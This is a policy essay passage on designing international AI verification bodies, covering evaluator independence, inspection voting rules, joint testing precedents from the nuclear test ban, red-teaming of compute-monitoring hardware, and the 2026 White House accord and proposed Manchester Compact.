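The closest AI proposal is in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). An organisation under government oversight would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and decide neutrally who audits whom. Because the fees would be opt-in, a company that disliked strict auditors could leave, which would give the clearinghouse a reason to keep its largest contributors happy. Compulsory fees would remove that pressure but not political pressure, and the proposal itself warns that recent Supreme Court decisions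 have made federal agencies less independent.

More than a hundred researchers and leaders of organisations have signed a less ambitious list of demands, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The list would bar AI companies from owning or governing the organisations that evaluate them from inside, or having other significant business with them. It would also bar payment that depends on the findings and give the evaluator full editorial control. An evaluator could meet all these conditions and still soften a report in the hope of being invited back. The forum also wants companies to admit several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements, which would make a softened report easier to spot.

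Rival states have no higher authority to run a central pool of funding. They could instead pay their shares into a fund several years in advance, so that neither could stop an unwelcome investigation by withholding money.

### Ruling, publishing and responding

Members of a ruling council tend to vote with their allies, so whether an inspection happens can depend heavily on the voting rule. Under the test-ban treaty, an inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council vote for it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it. Suppose an AI council has 40 members, of whom 15 want an inspection, 10 oppose it and 15 abstain to avoid offending anyone. The inspection would be blocked if starting it required a majority of all members, but would go ahead if stopping it required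 three quarters. The second rule suits AI better because a breakout leaves so little time. It also makes harassment easier, though limiting how many inspections each state can request would help.

The inspectors themselves have mixed motives. Their organisation may lose its budget if it never finds a violation, and may lose it sooner if it accuses its largest contributor. Its technical staff should therefore report what they measured and how uncertain it is, and leave others to judge whether there was a violation. At the nuclear test-ban organisation, for example, analysts describe a tremor and governments judge whether it was a nuclear test.

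Companies and governments agree most readily on publication, since both prefer to release good news. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to disclose their methods and findings, the access they had and the terms of the evaluation. A monitoring body could adopt this almost unchanged and add a fixed schedule. If it publishes a short statement every month, regardless of what it has found, nobody can learn anything from the timing, and a missing statement serves as a warning.

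Daley wants the parties to agree in advance on graduated consequences. MIRI's draft starts with diplomacy and sanctions but lets the coalition go as far as destroying a violator's AI infrastructure. MIRI expects leaders to carry out such a threat if they believe that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Leaders who only half believe it might hesitate, especially against a nuclear power. Milder first steps also make honest findings more likely. If a finding could lead to an attack, council members will demand near certainty before they endorse it, and technical staff who know this will word their reports cautiously.

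### Testing together before there is an agreement

The test ban's monitoring system was largely ready before the treaty was. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva, at Sweden's suggestion, set up the Group of Scientific Experts to study how countries could exchange seismic data. American and Soviet scientists both took part. The group was limited to technical questions, and governments would decide whether the result was good enough to police a ban.

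The group ran three large trials. In 1984 countries mostly exchanged simple measurements, such as when a tremor arrived and how strong it was. In 1991 they exchanged the full recordings as well. The third trial, which began in 1995, served as a prototype of the permanent system. Negotiators started work on the treaty in 1994 and finished in less than three years, partly because they could adopt a design their own scientists had tested.

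Daley takes this as evidence that shared testing can come before political agreement, and notes that two decades would be far too long for AI. In Gan's example of a pause, the whole agreement lasted 19 months. Daley suggests short cycles, beginning with unofficial exercises or with each country running its own version of the same test. Unofficial exercises have a precedent in 1986, when an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences put seismometers near the main Soviet test site while the two governments could not agree on inspections.

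Joint research can also become a substitute for agreement. A government that doesn't want a treaty can always ask for another trial, and politics was part of the reason the seismologists' work went on for so long. Setting the pass mark before each trial would make this tactic easier to spot.

The present network of AI institutes does some of this work. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with a mission statement covering research, testing and guidance. In late 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator at the same time, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members as Australia,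 Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance on best practice.

The network has published three joint testing exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first, a pilot, in November 2024. The second, in February 2025, included a test in several languages and one on cybersecurity. In July 2025 the network tested AI agents, without the United States. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which examined what each institute did in all three exercises, found no later one.

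*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes the third exercise. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity. In Singapore's part, the institutes tested two models as agents in nine languages, used two other models to judge the agents' behaviour, and then had people label the results. The main aim was to learn how to run such tests, and the scores mattered less.

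That is the right way to begin, and it resembles the seismologists' first trial, except that the seismologists included both rivals. The network leaves out China, and the other leading AI power missed its most recent test. The network also tests models, whereas an agreement on compute would need joint trials of network taps, power meters and sealed environments. Shih and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, discuss how the two countries could develop such mechanisms together in a way that both trust.

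### Paying someone to break the system

A monitoring device's developers and sellers want it to work, so someone else should try to defeat it. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a test site at Lucid Computing, a start-up that has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team, meaning a group whose job is to attack the system, decides what to test and publishes the results, including the failures. Amodo and Lucid both build verification technology, so the description is not independent, but the division of roles is sound because Lucid cannot drop a test that it expects to fail.

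Even a good red team can't show that attacks never succeed. If 20 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate of attacks of that kind could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The rate may be higher for kinds of attack that nobody tried.

A state that pays for attacks on a monitoring system, unlike a company, may want to keep the best attack for its own use. If only the United States funds the red team, China has reason to wonder what the team left out of its published results. Each state could instead pay its own team to attack identical equipment. Neither would have to reveal every weakness it found, but each would know what its own experts had failed to break, and could refuse to rely on the system until it was repaired.

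### The White House pact and the Manchester Compact

In December 2026 no shared monitoring body existed. The most prominent American arrangement was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed it on 29 September with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers that each company should have: internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports.

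On 3 December the companies agreed to set up the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). They will also "aim" for the board committee to meet by then. But the pledges are still voluntary (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

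Britain has proposed a broader "Manchester Compact". Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for the compact on 30 November and promised to put it at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims: people can tell when AI goes wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts can check them, and AI serves good purposes. Burnham added that the experts might work inside the laboratories, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

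| Design choice | White House pact | Manchester Compact, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Six American companies | G20 members, if they agree |
| Inspectors | An auditor that each company hires | Independent experts, possibly inside the laboratories |
| Who learns the findings | A committee of the company's own board | Governments and the public would learn of risks and incidents |
| Penalties | None stated | None announced |

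The pact repeats the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, since each company picks and pays its own auditor. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that Trump called the pact "morally binding" and that the administration announced no way to enforce it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves. Trump defended self-policing by arguing that the models are so complex that it is very hard for outsiders to get into them. That fairly describes the information asymmetry, but it is a reason to give outsiders more access and better tools.

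Still, six competitors accept outside auditors in principle under the pact, and a later law could build on that. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wants the auditors to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). That would matter more than the deadlines, because someone outside the company would then learn of a bad finding. State audit laws may eventually require part of this change.

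A federal overseer could be captured too. Trump has said he might create a ten-person board to police AI safety, without naming any members. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that AI executives and investors were among the largest individual donors in 2025 to a political committee aligned with him. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave it $25 million. A board appointed by Trump would therefore be policing some of his biggest supporters, though the donations do not show that anyone bought lenient terms. The task force that negotiated the dates has a different problem. Its chairman is the director of national intelligence, and no foreign company or government would willingly open its records to auditors who answered to him.

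The compact is better designed on paper than the network of institutes but has much less institutional support. The G20 includes both the United States and China, which the network does not. However, it has no inspectors or permanent staff, and it works by consensus, so one unwilling member can strip the text of substance. Britain has said that its AI Security Institute will publish details of new standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Britain is putting an international agreement ahead of a domestic AI law. For now, then, it is asking others to accept checks that it does not impose at home. Britain also hosts Google DeepMind, so the Lowy Institute's worry about inspectors with their own laboratories applies to it too.

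Liam Byrne, a member of parliament, asked Burnham whether the laboratories would follow his principles, given how much evidence Anthropic had redacted from an evaluator's publication. Burnham replied that the principles came partly from his talks with the companies, some of which wanted governments to step in. A company can want governments to intervene and still resist a particular inspector, so the best evidence of cooperation will be the terms of access that companies accept.

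### Countries left out and countries that stay out

Many governments have no part in these arrangements. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. A body limited to the United States and China would be quicker to set up and leak less information. But other countries would bear the risks of American and Chinese AI without being able to check whether the two were keeping their promises or had quietly agreed to overlook each other's breaches.

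Smaller countries are harder to ignore if they operate part of the monitoring system than if they only have a vote. Kenya is the only African member of the network of AI safety institutes, and even a member has less influence over a test's result if it comments afterwards than if it designs the test and runs the models. Smaller countries can contribute both people and sites. Tests in nine languages need people who speak them, and Australia hosts 21 of the nuclear test ban's monitoring facilities, the third most of any country. The Lowy Institute wants Australia to build a similar role in AI by letting researchers try out monitoring equipment in its data centres.

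If members stop developing frontier AI, a state that refuses to join has more to gain by continuing, and it might acquire chips and researchers that members no longer use. MIRI's draft agreement would let existing chips keep running today's models under monitoring, so fewer of them would be sold off at low prices. Members could also refuse to sell new chips to outsiders, which would be very effective while so few factories make them. It would become less effective as China's own chip industry grows, unless China is a member, and smugglers have already moved chips through third countries.

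A workable offer must include benefits as well as refusals. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised access to civilian nuclear technology to countries that renounced nuclear weapons, and an AI agreement could promise monitored chips or the use of advanced models in return for inspections. MIRI would also allow force, as a last resort, against a country that never signed. That country would then be subject to an inspection body it had no part in designing, based on evidence that only two governments had seen in full. If the coalition wants other countries to accept that evidence, it will have to let some of them help collect it.
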